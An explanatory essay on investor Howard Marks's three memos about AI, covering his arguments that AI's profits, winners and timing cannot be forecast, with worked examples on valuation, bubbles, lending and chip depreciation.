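# Howard Marks on what cannot be known about AI's effect on profits, investors and jobs

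## Howard Marks and his three memos on AI

Howard Marks is an American investor and a co-founder of Oaktree Capital Management, a Los Angeles firm known mainly for lending and for buying the debt of troubled companies. He has written public memos to clients since 1990. Three of them, from December 2025, February 2026 and November 2026, are about artificial intelligence. In all three he says that AI will matter enormously and that nobody can predict how it will develop, who will make money from it or when. He writes as a credit investor who has spent most of his working life judging whether borrowers will repay.

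Marks started in stock research at Citibank and did not plan to leave it. On a July 2026 podcast, which 龙 covers in *霍华德·马克斯：AI改变了我的判断* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he said the bank pushed him out of stocks and into its bond department in 1978. Three months later, the department's head asked him to find out what a man named Milken was doing in California with high-yield bonds. These are the debts of companies with weak credit, and they pay more interest to compensate for the higher risk of default. Marks attributes the career that followed to luck. In 1995, when Marks was 49, he and his colleague Bruce Karsh left their employer and founded Oaktree.

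Oaktree made its best-known gamble in 2008. It had raised $11 billion to buy distressed debt, then the largest such fund in history, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and many people expected the financial system to follow. No past data covered that situation. Marks and Karsh reasoned that if the system did collapse, it would make no difference whether they had invested, but if it survived and they had not invested, they would have failed their clients. Karsh then invested about $450 million a week for 15 weeks. Marks similarly thinks that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for staying out altogether. The parallel is loose, because fear had pushed prices down in 2008 and the lower prices compensated Oaktree for the uncertainty, whereas buyers of AI shares have mostly had to pay prices that hope had pushed up.

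### Price, value and bubbles

Marks is a "value" investor. Value investors estimate an asset's intrinsic value from the money they expect it to earn, then compare that value with its price. In a Beijing interview on 8 November 2026, which 东方财富网 carried as *专访霍华德·马克斯* (2026), he described the method as working out what a company will earn in five years, valuing the company on that basis, and then deciding whether its shares or bonds are worth buying. In the short run, price changes more than value, and investors' moods drive the price changes. A superb company can therefore be a bad purchase if its price is too high, and Marks can admire AI and doubt the price of AI shares without contradicting himself.

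The p/e ratio, a share's price divided by the company's yearly earnings per share, is a rough measure of how expensive a share is. A $100 share in a company that earns $5 a share has a p/e of 20. Investors accept a high ratio when they expect profits to grow, so the ratio gives some idea of how much growth they have already paid for. In October 2026 the five largest technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of big American companies, had an average p/e of about 23 on forecast earnings. The figure at the peak of the internet boom in 2000 was about 65, as 黃 reported in *AI類股接連下挫、華爾街頻喊泡沫 投資大師馬克斯不認同* (2026). The lower figure is reassuring only if the companies earn as much as forecast, and Marks's main point is that nobody can forecast those earnings well.

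In *Is It a Bubble?* (2025), Marks quotes Bob O'Leary, Oaktree's co-chief executive, who argues that equity is the right way to bet on a technology that a few winners will dominate. Shareholders own part of a company and their gains have no limit, while lenders receive at most their money back plus fixed interest. Both can lose everything they put in. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of ten start-ups, and nine fail while the tenth grows fiftyfold. An investor who bought shares ends up with $50 million, while one who lent the money at 8% gets back $1.08 million after a year and loses the other $9 million. The argument for equity works only if the investor's ten companies include the eventual winner.

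A bubble is a period in which excessive optimism lifts prices far above what likely earnings can justify. Marks attributes bubbles to investors who become too hopeful about a new technology, not to the technology itself. Early buyers make large gains, and onlookers feel envy and regret, then buy too without asking whether the price leaves room for a reasonable return. This happens more easily when the technology is new, because there is no history to restrain anyone's imagination. A bubble can therefore form around a real technology, as it did with the internet, and people who bought internet shares in early 2000 lost a great deal of money.

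### His method and its limits

In December 2025 Marks described himself as "no techie" and said he knew no more about AI than most generalist investors. He also said he was not active in the stock market but watched it to gauge investor psychology.

He thinks this ignorance matters less than it might seem. By his own account, two of his best calls were his warning about internet and technology stocks in January 2000 and his warnings in 2005–07 about careless lending before the financial crisis. He had no special knowledge of the internet, or of the securities made from risky home loans at the center of the later crash. He watched what investors were doing and described what was foolish about it. He thinks the description was the useful part, and that arguing over whether to use the word "bubble" can get in the way of good judgment.

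Marks's record is impressive, but it is weak evidence because he picked the two cases himself, with hindsight, and doesn't say how often he saw folly and no crash followed. The cases do show that a person can spot trouble in a market without understanding the product, but not that the same person can predict how large the product's profits will be, and Marks doesn't claim otherwise.

Marks then separates two possibilities that are usually treated as one question: AI companies might be spending recklessly, and investors might be paying too much for a share in the results. He says he has "absolutely no ability to judge" the first and will try to stick to the second, but he does so only loosely. In the December memo he writes at length about how AI companies borrow and the deals they make with one another, and in February he wrote that builders of AI infrastructure would probably waste a lot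 of capital. But he based that prediction on earlier building booms without examining anyone's plans, and an outsider can't do much more than that.

Marks applied the method several times in the autumn of 2026. In a Bloomberg interview in October, which 黃 summarizes, he said that investors in a true bubble lose their fear of risk, and that Wall Street was worrying about an AI bubble too constantly to have lost it. On 30 October the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell at one point by almost 3% and the chipmaker Intel by almost 30%. According to 金融界's *霍华德·马克斯谈美股回调* (2026), Marks told CNBC that day that such setbacks were healthy and that the dangerous time is when everyone believes nothing can fail. In Beijing nine days later he said that opinion had swung from extreme optimism around the start of the year to unease, and that the lower prices might already reflect some of the risk.

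It is debatable how much comfort to take from all this worrying, since people can talk about a real bubble for years before it bursts. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, used the phrase "irrational exuberance" in December 1996. The internet bubble burst more than three years later, after much public worry about it.

### The three memos

*Is It a Bubble?* came out on 9 December 2025, after clients in Asia and the Middle East had asked Marks about an AI bubble during his visits the month before. He wrote that investors were certainly exuberant about AI, but that virtually no one could say whether the exuberance was irrational, and that the answer would become clear only years later. But he did say that transformative technologies have regularly drawn in too much money, and that if AI turned out differently, "that will be a first." A postscript set out his fears about employment,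 and Bloomberg's *Howard Marks Says AI Terrifying for Jobs, Queries Debt Cost* (2025) opened with them the same day.

The second memo, *AI Hurtles Ahead*, followed eleven weeks later, on 26 February 2026. Early that month, Marks's son Andrew, a venture capitalist who works with AI every day, had told him that he had to update the December memo because so much had happened. Marks went back to the younger technologists who had helped him with the first memo, and one of them suggested that he ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a tutorial on AI and what had changed. Marks built the new memo largely from the 10,000-word tutorial that Claude wrote.

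Its main idea is that AI has three levels of capability. At the first, a user asks a question and the model answers it. At the second, the model can search, analyze and carry out tasks, but only as the user directs. At the third, AI systems called agents take a goal, work out the steps themselves, check the result and hand over a finished product. According to Claude, AI was at the first level in 2023, the second in 2024 and the third by early 2026. Claude described the commercial difference between the second and third levels as the difference between a $50 billion market and one worth trillions. Marks considered the third level the important new development. He argued that railroads, computers and the internet were tools that people directed, and that no earlier technology could act on its own.

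The obvious difficulty with this source is that Anthropic sells Claude, and Marks's advisers had helped him write instructions that tailored the tutorial to his memos and ways of thinking. He wrote of his "awe" at the output, which included his favorite metaphors, jokes and answers to objections he had not yet raised. In July, one of the podcast's hosts suggested that he sounded a little enchanted. Marks replied, in 龙's account, that it depended on what one meant by emotional, and that a system able to discuss its own strengths and limits and to use what it knew about him was truly extraordinary. Those abilities are a fair reason to think better of the technology, but not to trust the market estimates in the same document.

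Marks was more careful about AI as an investment. Claude had argued against a bubble on the grounds that the technology is real and demand for it exceeds supply. Marks replied that demand growth could slow or builders could get ahead of it, and that Claude had not addressed whether the prices of AI assets were appropriate. He also saw a sign of how slowly people absorb new information in the fall of around 7% in many software stocks on 3 February. Investors had suddenly become afraid of what AI could do to the software business, although Anthropic's coding products had been growing very fast for a year or more.

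The third memo, *A Layman Thinks About AI*, is dated 11 November 2026. In it, Marks asks whether one should invest in AI and whether one can do so intelligently. He works through eleven questions, saying at the outset that he can't answer them definitively. He argues that AI is too important to ignore, but that an investor has to be right about an unusually large number of things at once. He declines to comment on recent swings in share prices because his subject is the long term.

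The first of the eleven questions is how AI does what it does. Marks again asked Claude, which replied that people know almost perfectly what a model is made of and how its makers trained it, but surprisingly little about how it arrives at an answer. Developers train a model by having it guess the next word in a text and slightly adjusting billions of internal settings after each wrong guess, trillions of times over. Nobody writes the rules that result. Researchers can explain small parts of how a model works, for instance that when it composes a rhymed poem, it picks the rhyming word before it writes the line. Oaktree's summary of the memo mentions two of the later questions, who will profit from AI and what it means for the credit markets.

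### What he changed his mind about

The memos show a smaller change than Marks described in July, when he said that he had raised his opinion of AI and its potential and had rewritten the December memo from scratch. He called the February memo an addendum. In December he had already written that AI might be less a tool for mankind than a replacement, and that it was likely to differ from earlier inventions in kind as well as degree. In February he added the autonomy of agents as a reason for this view, and said that if he had to guess, people were more likely to be underestimating AI's potential than overestimating it. He also became somewhat less worried about the building boom, since more of the spending was now going into capacity for existing customers and less into training models in the hope of finding customers.

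His conclusions for investors hardly changed. He still expected builders to waste capital, still thought it impossible to say whether the investment would earn an adequate return, and repeated his December advice to take a moderate position word for word. His worry about jobs was also the same.

In December Marks reported that AI could write computer code at a world-class level. Yet later, in Beijing, he named Claude's takeover of coding, and the alarm it caused about software companies, as the surprise of 2026. He had known the technical fact but had not foreseen its effect on the market. This is only one case, but it bears on his thesis more directly than he seems to have noticed, because it shows how little an accurate view of the technology may tell an investor about what happens next.

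### His financial interests

Marks has a financial interest in AI, as he acknowledged in December. Oaktree had made a few investments in data centers, the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs. Its parent company, the asset manager Brookfield, was raising a $10 billion fund for AI infrastructure, with commitments from sovereign wealth funds and from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On 3 August 2026 Brookfield completed its purchase of the rest of Oaktree, according to 东方财富网, and Marks, still Oaktree's co-chairman, also chairs Brookfield's Investment Solutions Group. He said in Beijing that Oaktree mostly does not invest in technology, which may well be true of the firm but leaves out Brookfield's fund.

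A group that raises money for data centers benefits when clients believe that AI is too important to sit out, which is half of Marks's message. The other half, that builders may put up too many data centers and some owners may go bankrupt, is awkward for the fund but less so for a specialist in distressed debt, since a glut would give such a firm plenty to buy cheaply. These interests don't refute Marks's case, but they are a reason to judge it by the evidence he offers: an argument about the limits of forecasting, the record of past technologies and the finances of today's AI companies, and economic reasoning about work.

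## The argument that AI's course cannot be forecast

In the November 2026 memo, Marks starts with the odds facing "top-down" investors, who work from the state of the economy to the choice of a share. They have to be right about the economy, the industry, the company and the market. Suppose they have a 60% chance of being right about each, which Marks thinks is probably generous. If the four outcomes are independent, so that being right about one doesn't improve the odds on another, the chance of being right about all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

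He then lists six things that an AI investor must judge: how the technology will develop, how much demand there will be for compute (the computing capacity used to train and run AI models), what the industry's competitive structure will be, who will benefit, whether financing will be available, and when all this will happen. Marks doesn't calculate the odds for these six, but his calculation can be extended to them as an illustration. If an investor has a 60% chance of being right on each, the chance of getting all six right is about 5%. At 80% each, it is 26%. An even chance of getting all six right would require about 89% on each.

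Nobody has measured any of these percentages, including Marks's 60%. He also asks only that the investor be "at least somewhat right" on each point, which is easier than being exactly right. The calculation shows how quickly moderate doubts add up, but not how large the doubts about AI should be.

### Why AI might be harder to predict

The same multiplication applies to any new industry. People who bought railroad shares in the 1860s also had to judge demand, competition and financing. Marks therefore needs separate reasons to think these judgments are harder to make about AI.

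His best argument concerns demand, whose growth Marks called "totally unpredictable" in December 2025. One of his younger advisers had pointed out that in a year or two AI might be able to do 10 or 100 times as much. People would use such a system for different work, so present use is a poor guide to future use. The adviser asked how anyone could know how many data centers the world will need, or how even a successful company could know how much computing capacity to contract for. Companies have to order that capacity well before they know how much they will need.

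The autonomy of AI agents also makes AI's course harder to forecast. Marks wrote in February that engineers designed railroads and computers to do jobs people were already doing, whereas AI may take on tasks nobody had imagined. If it does, an analyst can't estimate the market by adding up the work that exists today.

AI's makers also can't fully explain how it works, as Claude had told Marks. Claude compared their position to having a record of every trade in a market and still not knowing why prices moved. Marks calls this a non-financial question. It is a weaker reason for doubt than the other two, because people often follow a trend to predict things whose workings they don't understand. The missing explanation matters more when the trend breaks, because nobody knows what had sustained it.

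According to 龙, Marks said on the July podcast that he had never found anything so hard to predict and had never felt this way about the internet. He had gone further in March, saying that AI was making the world itself more unpredictable than ever, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Marks on Unpredictability, Importance and Investing in AI* (2026).

Some of Marks's own examples suggest that AI is less unusual than he argues. To show how slowly the computer spread, he repeats a probably apocryphal remark by IBM's Thomas Watson that there was a world market for perhaps five computers. He also quotes Ken Olsen, the founder of Digital Equipment Corporation, who reportedly said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to want a computer at home. If industry leaders were that wrong, the computer's course was also very hard to predict.

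A clearer difference is how fast AI has spread. Engineers finished ENIAC, the first computer, in 1945, and IBM began selling personal computers for general use only in the early 1980s. By Marks's figures, some 400 million people were using AI by February 2026, only about two years after businesses began to treat it as a general-purpose technology. Investors therefore have less time to notice a mistake before it costs them money, although they also find out about it sooner.

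### Why the usual valuation method fails

A value investor has to estimate what a company will earn in five years. On 2 November 2026, Marks questioned whether anyone could do this reliably for a company such as Anthropic, according to *Billionaire Howard Marks Has a Warning for AI Investors* (Duprey, 2026). Duprey adds an example of what goes wrong without a good estimate. If an investor expects earnings of $5 a share, a $100 share costs 20 times future earnings. If the price falls to $80 but the estimate falls to $3, the share costs almost 27 times future earnings, so it has become more expensive relative to those earnings even though its price has dropped.

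In June, Marks offered to bet anyone who named Anthropic's net earnings for 2036 that the figure would not be within 50% of the truth, according to Phillips's *Howard Marks* (2026). 虎嗅网's *李录出席哥伦比亚商学院第36届格雷厄姆与多德论坛，谈AI、中国转型与全球秩序* (2026) gives $2 trillion as the valuation for Anthropic's stock-market listing. If investors pay 20 times earnings, a ratio chosen for illustration, that valuation requires a yearly profit of $100 billion. If an investor predicts $100 billion for 2036 and loses the bet, Anthropic will have earned less than $67 billion or more than $200 billion. The investor would have had no way of telling whether the company would be worth, at the same ratio, less than $1.3 trillion or more than $4 trillion.

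In the same interview, Marks described a spectrum of investing that runs from analyzing ordinary, understandable companies to speculating on futuristic companies that nobody can describe. He said that most of the popular AI shares are much nearer the speculative end than their buyers like to admit. In Phillips's account, speculation means making a forecast without honestly allowing for the chance that it is wrong. By that definition, two people could buy shares in the same AI company and only one of them would be speculating, if the other had allowed for being wrong.

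Marks considers some AI companies safer than others. He sees Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as the safer choices because their established businesses generate a lot of cash, and he compares private AI start-ups to lottery tickets. He places Anthropic and Nvidia in between, and thinks they have "a high probability" of still being successful in five or ten years. That forecast is fairly confident, given that he also says no one knows what the future holds. It is consistent with the bet, because a company can succeed and still earn half of what its shareholders expected, but it means Marks is mainly uncertain about how much these companies will earn.

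### All-in, all-out and the change of mood

Marks thinks that people who are sure there is a bubble and people who are sure there isn't one both claim too much. He wrote in December that "bubbles are best identified in retrospect." He quoted the investor John Templeton, who alerted him to the danger of the words "this time it's different" but reckoned that things really are different 20% of the time. Marks thinks it may take about ten years to judge whether the spending on AI infrastructure has paid off, according to EconoTimes' *Howard Marks Says AI Infrastructure Payoff May Take About 10 Years* (2026).

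Marks therefore advises against going "all-in" without admitting that this means ruin if things go badly, and against staying "all-out" and risking missing one of the great technological advances. He prefers a moderate position, taken selectively and prudently. On the July podcast he illustrated the danger of certainty with a person who bets as if an outcome were 100% certain when its real probability is 80%, and then the less likely outcome happens.

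In November Marks wrote that investors never know everything about an investment and make their biggest mistakes when they think they do. But he said their job is to take risks in pursuit of profit. He concluded that, given AI's potential, "we can't decline to participate" merely because the future is unclear.

Marks expects investors' moods to swing widely when nobody can calculate what a company is worth. In a conversation in Beijing, which 东方财富网 carried, his example was the swing from optimism to unease during 2026. Early in the year, prices rose daily and investors treated every announcement as good news. He said optimistic investors can ignore bad news, while worried ones react violently to it. Investors see conditions jump from flawless to hopeless when they really vary between pretty good and not so good. He did not suggest trading on these jumps. In the interview that Duprey covers,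 he said there is "no reward in the investment business for hyperactivity."

American shares remained expensive even though investors had become much more anxious about AI. The Shiller CAPE divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. Marks put it near 42 in June, and 黃 reported about 41 in mid-October, after several falls in technology shares but before the sharp one on 30 October. The ratio peaked at 44 during the internet boom.

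### What the arithmetic leaves out

Marks says his 13% assumes independence, but the six judgments about AI depend on one another. If models improve quickly, demand for compute will probably grow, which will make lenders more willing to finance data centers. Suppose an investor has a 60% chance of being right about the technology and, after each correct judgment, an 80% chance of being right about the next. The chance of getting all six right is then about 20%, roughly four times what it would be if the judgments were independent and each had a 60% chance of being right. If the six were always all right or all wrong, the chance would be 60%.

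But the same connections make a mistake more expensive. An investor who is too hopeful about demand is probably too hopeful about financing as well, and all their AI holdings may fall at once. In Beijing, Marks said that investors used to spread their risk by investing in steel, Coca-Cola and computers, because demand for one had little to do with demand for the others. He thinks this works less well now that a few large themes, including AI, affect most companies.

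An investor can also make money without being right about all six. Someone who owns shares in many AI companies doesn't have to pick the winner, provided the winner is among them, and someone who can wait 20 years may survive a bad guess about timing. Even a very unlikely success can justify a bet if it pays enough. In December, Marks gave the example of Etched, a start-up that had raised $120 million to make AI chips. If its investors owned the whole company, and it had one chance in a thousand of becoming worth $1 trillion, their stake would be worth $1 billion on average, over eight times what they paid.

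Marks calls this "lottery-ticket thinking." He has no objection to the calculation, which good venture capitalists make every day, but he thinks dreaming of a trillion dollars stops people from choosing sensible probabilities. His argument that AI's course cannot be forecast is strongest here, because hardly anyone could look at a young chip company and tell one chance in a thousand from one in ten thousand. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the stake is worth $100 million on average and the investors have overpaid.

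The same multiplication applies to skeptics' detailed predictions. A person who bets on an AI crash next year has to be right that demand will disappoint, that lenders will pull back, that share prices don't already allow for this, and that the crash will come next year. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is again 13%. A skeptic who simply doesn't buy needs much less to go right, because one serious disappointment could spoil the returns of everyone who bought.

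### What recent forecasts got wrong

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly all were too low. If progress were simply unpredictable, the forecasts should have missed in both directions. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected much too little. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

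| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
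| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million reward each. Their median answer was about 2054, but by Todd's account AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

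Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated early doublings in test scores as small steps, though on a steady trend a score that doubles from 2% to 4% may later double from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. This looks like a bias that people can fix, and the experts' lead over the superforecasters suggests that knowing the field helps. Both findings count against the idea that everyone is equally ignorant about AI.

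These wrong forecasts count for less than their number suggests, however, because many forecasters may have shared one assumption, that progress would fall back to its earlier pace. They would have looked wise if it had. Anyone who now corrects for the error still has to guess how long the fast trend will last. Forecasters can also overcorrect. *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, was too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, first put actual progress on its numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace and later at about 75%.

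Yet the same scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was around $65 billion, according to Todd. A forecast can overestimate the technology and still underestimate sales. The reverse may happen too, since Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in combined revenue by the end of 2026 could prove too high. Most forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were still right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now.

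Profits are even harder to forecast, because a profit is the difference between two large numbers. A company with $100 billion in revenue and $90 billion in costs makes $10 billion. If revenue turns out 10% higher and costs stay the same, the profit doubles, but if costs are about 11% higher instead, the profit disappears. The superforecasters' revenue estimate was not far off by the standards of the field, but an equally good revenue estimate could still leave an investor with no idea of the profit.

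Better forecasting tools may help eventually. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He lists conditional questions, about how one event would change the chances of another, among the remaining challenges. Marks's six judgments involve many such questions, including whether, if compute became much cheaper, AI companies would keep the savings or have to pass them on to customers.

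### Does ignorance support a moderate position?

A person who knew nothing about AI's future would have no reason to put 10% of their money into it instead of none or half. Marks favors a moderate investment because he also believes AI's potential is vast, which is a forecast, and judges ruin to be worse than a missed gain. His decision to invest after Lehman's collapse required fewer assumptions, because the choice mattered only if the financial system survived. AI investors can't ignore the bad outcome, because if AI shares do badly, people who stayed out will be better off.

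Li Lu, a value investor who chairs Himalaya Capital, drew a different lesson in an October talk covered by 虎嗅网. He said that investors should stay within their "circle of competence", meaning the businesses they understand, and that the rush of money into AI had left other excellent companies cheap. An investor who can't value AI companies could therefore buy something else. Marks says such an investor might miss something enormous, but he also says the fear of missing out helps inflate bubbles.

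What counts as a moderate position is also unclear. Marks noted in December that AI shares had supplied the vast majority of the S&P 500's gains. Anyone with an ordinary index fund therefore already owns a lot of them. To be moderate, that person might have to sell some, while someone who owns only bonds might have to buy some. Marks gives no percentage, so it is hard to imagine a result that would prove the advice wrong.

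His warning against going all-in is easier to defend, because investors know how much they can afford to lose better than they know what AI will earn. If AI shares fell by 80%, someone with a tenth of their savings in them would lose 8% of their savings, and someone with everything in them would lose 80%. Most people can decide against investing everything without having an opinion about AI. To choose between investing 5% and 30% of their savings, they would need some idea of how likely such a fall is and how much they might gain otherwise.

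## Who will profit, and why early investors may lose

To judge how likely a large fall is, Marks looks at what happened to early investors in other technologies. In December 2025 he quoted Warren Buffett, who had said in 1999 that anyone who foresaw how cars would change America would have wanted to own car companies, yet only three of some 2,000 survived.

Marks took two more cases from an article in *Wired*. When the Radio Corporation of America began broadcasting in 1919, radio was obviously powerful, but nobody knew how it would make money. It might have advertised department stores, carried Sunday sermons or sold advertising around entertainment. Radio shares peaked in 1929 and then lost 97% of their value. Investors poured money into aviation after Charles Lindbergh flew alone from New York to Paris in 1927, and aviation shares fell 96% between May 1929 and May 1932. The article drew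 on Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland, who wrote that expert investors had been right about the importance of air travel. But the market expected profits too soon.

These figures make the technologies look worse than they were. The Dow Jones index of large American companies also fell by 89% between 1929 and 1932, leaving about $11 of every $100 held at the peak, against $4 in aviation and $3 in radio. Investors in the new technologies did worse, but most of their loss came from a crash that hit nearly every share. Buffett's count has a different weakness because it counts companies rather than money. General Motors, for example, bought several other car makers, and their owners got something for them.

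Oaktree's Bob O'Leary gives the example of Lycos and MySpace, early leaders in search and social media that lost to later companies, Google and Facebook. Investors who don't know who will win usually buy a bit of everything, but someone who owned every well-known search company in 1997 would still have missed Google, which didn't exist yet.

According to 网易's *霍华德·马克斯：一个外行对AI的思考，谁能从AI投资中赚到钱？* (2026), Marks pointed out in the November memo that most people had not heard of OpenAI or Anthropic a few years earlier. He also listed internet companies that faded (Napster, Yahoo and Netscape) and others that won (Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Google). But Microsoft and Apple were already about 20 years old when the internet boom began, so the list doesn't show that upstarts usually win.

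Picking winners appears to be hard in any industry. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder found in 2018 that the best 4% of listed American companies accounted for the stock market's entire gain over Treasury bills since 1926.

### Bubbles that leave something behind

Marks borrows a distinction between two kinds of bubble from *Boom*, a book by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber. In a "mean-reversion bubble", investors chase a financial fad that promises returns without risk, such as the securities made from risky home loans in the 2000s. The fad passes and the world goes back to how it was. In an "inflection bubble", investors chase a technology that permanently changes the world, such as the railroad or the internet. Hobart and Huber consider inflection bubbles useful because they fund construction and experiments that patient investors might have taken decades to pay for.

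Marks agrees, but adds that inflection bubbles destroy wealth too. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a cable network that earns only $3 million a year. The company goes bankrupt and a new owner buys the network for $10 million. The new owner earns 30% a year, customers get cheap service, and the original investors have lost most of their money. Marks expects the same to happen to some data centers if companies build too many.

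His claim that AI would be "a first" if it escaped this pattern is too strong, because he supports it with technologies that people remember because they had bubbles. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Goldfarb and Kirsch compared major innovations that produced bubbles with others that did not. They found that bubbles were more likely when a technology's business prospects were very uncertain, it made a good story, and inexperienced investors could buy shares in companies focused almost entirely on it.

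AI already had the uncertainty and the story in 2025, but its two best-known specialists, OpenAI and Anthropic, were private companies. Anthropic's stock-market listing lets the public buy shares in one of them. The historical cases therefore give good reason to worry about AI shares. They show that investors can be right about a technology and still lose money on it, but they don't establish how likely that is to happen again.

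### Who keeps the savings

Even if AI saves businesses a great deal of money, the companies that sell it may not earn much from those savings. In December, Marks asked whether one or two sellers would be able to charge high prices or many would compete on price, and he thought a mixture most likely. If several models become about equally good at a job, customers will choose the cheapest. China's low-cost models add to the pressure on prices. But 网易 reports that Marks names Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all of the leading chips, as proof that a company with few rivals can already earn large profits from AI.

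Companies that use AI may not keep the savings either. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and costs of 90, and AI cuts its costs to 75, including what it pays for the AI.

| Situation | Revenue | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| The company uses AI and prices hold | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| All companies use AI and compete on price | 85 | 75 | 10 |
| Only its rivals use AI, and they cut prices | 85 | 90 | −5 |
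| The company uses AI, prices hold, and the AI seller charges 12 more | 100 | 87 | 13 |

In the price war, the company's customers get all 15 of the savings and its profit returns to where it started. The company still has to buy the AI, because it would lose 5 without it. Companies can therefore adopt AI rapidly without increasing their profits, and an investor can't infer from a company's enthusiasm for AI that its shareholders will benefit.

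Past innovations mostly benefited customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of technological advances between 1948 and 2001 as profit beyond a normal return. This is an average over the whole economy, and 2% of a very large total can still make a few shareholders very rich. The estimate is bad news mainly for investors who pay share prices that are justified only if AI companies keep a much larger share.

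Marks adds that governments may also take a share of AI's profits, a possibility investors rarely discuss. If AI replaces many workers, governments will lose income tax revenue and may tax AI to replace it. He asks what tax bracket AI will be in, given that many high earners already pay more than 50% in combined taxes.

For the November memo, Marks had Claude rate how predictable AI is. Claude gave it 3 out of 10 overall, with 6 or 7 for the direction of the technology but only about 2 for how fast profits will come, how large they will be and who will get them. These ratings are one model's opinion on a scale nobody has defined. In Benjamin Todd's review of recent forecasts, forecasters missed by much more on mathematics tests than on revenue, which is some evidence against Claude's ranking. But Claude was asked about profit, not revenue, and the table shows how the same technology can leave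 a company with a profit of 25 or 10.

### Lottery tickets

Marks uses the chip start-up Etched as an example of lottery-ticket thinking. It looked like a bargain at $120 million only because he assumed a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and a value of $1 trillion if it succeeded. He made up both numbers, choosing $1 trillion because it was a fifth of Nvidia's peak value. If the odds stayed the same but success meant a $100 billion company, which would still be extraordinary, the stake would be worth less on average than the investors paid.

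The calculation also overstates the real investors' return, because their $120 million bought only part of the company. Etched had bet on a single design, the transformer, on which today's language models are built. Its chief executive said the company would die if transformers went away.

In November 2025 Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion, higher than Etched's. When it raised its first $2 billion, it had no product and would not tell investors what it planned to build. At $50 billion, a buyer who hopes for a $1 trillion company needs a 5% chance of success just to break even on average, so one in 20 start-ups at that price would have to become one of the most valuable companies in the world. The buyer also gives up the interest the money could have earned while waiting for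 the result.

### Why lenders should be more careful

Someone who lends to these companies has no chance of a huge gain, so, as O'Leary argued, one spectacular winner can't make up for nine failed loans. If nine borrowers in ten repay nothing, the lender would have to charge the tenth 900% interest to break even. At a more ordinary 8% for one year, the lender loses money if more than about 7% of borrowers repay nothing. If the lender recovers half the money from those that fail, the limit rises to about 14%.

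Marks's rule is that it is fine to lend to a venture whose outcome is uncertain, but not to one whose outcome is "purely a matter of conjecture." He admits that people who understand the difference can still get it wrong. In Marks's December memo, the analyst Gil Luria contrasts Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have customers waiting and plenty of cash from other businesses, with a start-up that borrows to build data centers for another start-up when both are losing money.

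Marks was uneasy even about loans to strong companies. Alphabet and Meta had sold 30-year bonds to pay for AI, at interest rates no more than one percentage point above those on US government bonds. He asked whether such a small premium could justify 30 years of technological uncertainty. The premium may be more generous than it looks, because one point is enough to offset an almost 1% chance each year that the company defaults and repays nothing. Over 30 years, that is about a one in four chance. Alphabet and Meta have large businesses apart from AI, and many lenders would put their chance of total default well below that. But lenders also want compensation for bearing the uncertainty, and they get no share of the gains if AI succeeds.

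Some of the borrowing is harder to see because it doesn't appear in a company's own accounts. A company can set up a separate entity with partners, called a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows to build a data center and then collects rent from it. In November 2025, for example, about 20 banks arranged a loan of roughly $18 billion for a data center campus in New Mexico where Oracle will be the tenant. Investors had noticed Oracle's obligations, and by early December the annual cost of insuring its debt against default had risen to 1.25% of the amount insured.

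### Data centers and the life of a chip

Marks accepts part of the argument that investing in data centers avoids the problem of picking winners, since every AI company needs computing capacity. According to 网易, he thinks a lender to a data center with a long lease has to be right about fewer things than a shareholder in an AI company. The lender mainly has to judge whether the tenant can pay, what the contract says, whether there will be enough power, and what the building will be worth after the lease ends.

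He warns that local residents may oppose a site, that power or cooling equipment may arrive late, and that some leases let the tenant leave early under certain conditions. He expects the gap between good and bad investments to be wider than usual for infrastructure.

Most of the money goes into the chips, and nobody is sure how long they will remain useful. The tenant usually bears the risk that they become obsolete, but some lenders have accepted chips as security. Suppose a company borrows $100 million to buy chips and repays the loan in equal parts over ten years. If the chips are worthless after five years, the company still owes $50 million but can no longer use the chips to earn the money to repay it.

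Uncertainty about how long chips will last also affects reported profits, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its expected life. For example, a company might buy chips for $100 million, earn $40 million a year from them and spend $15 million a year running them. If the chips last six years, they cost about $17 million a year and the company makes a profit of about $8 million a year. If they last three years, they cost about $33 million a year and the company loses about $8 million a year. A p/e ratio based on the six-year assumption would be meaningless if the chips lasted only three years.

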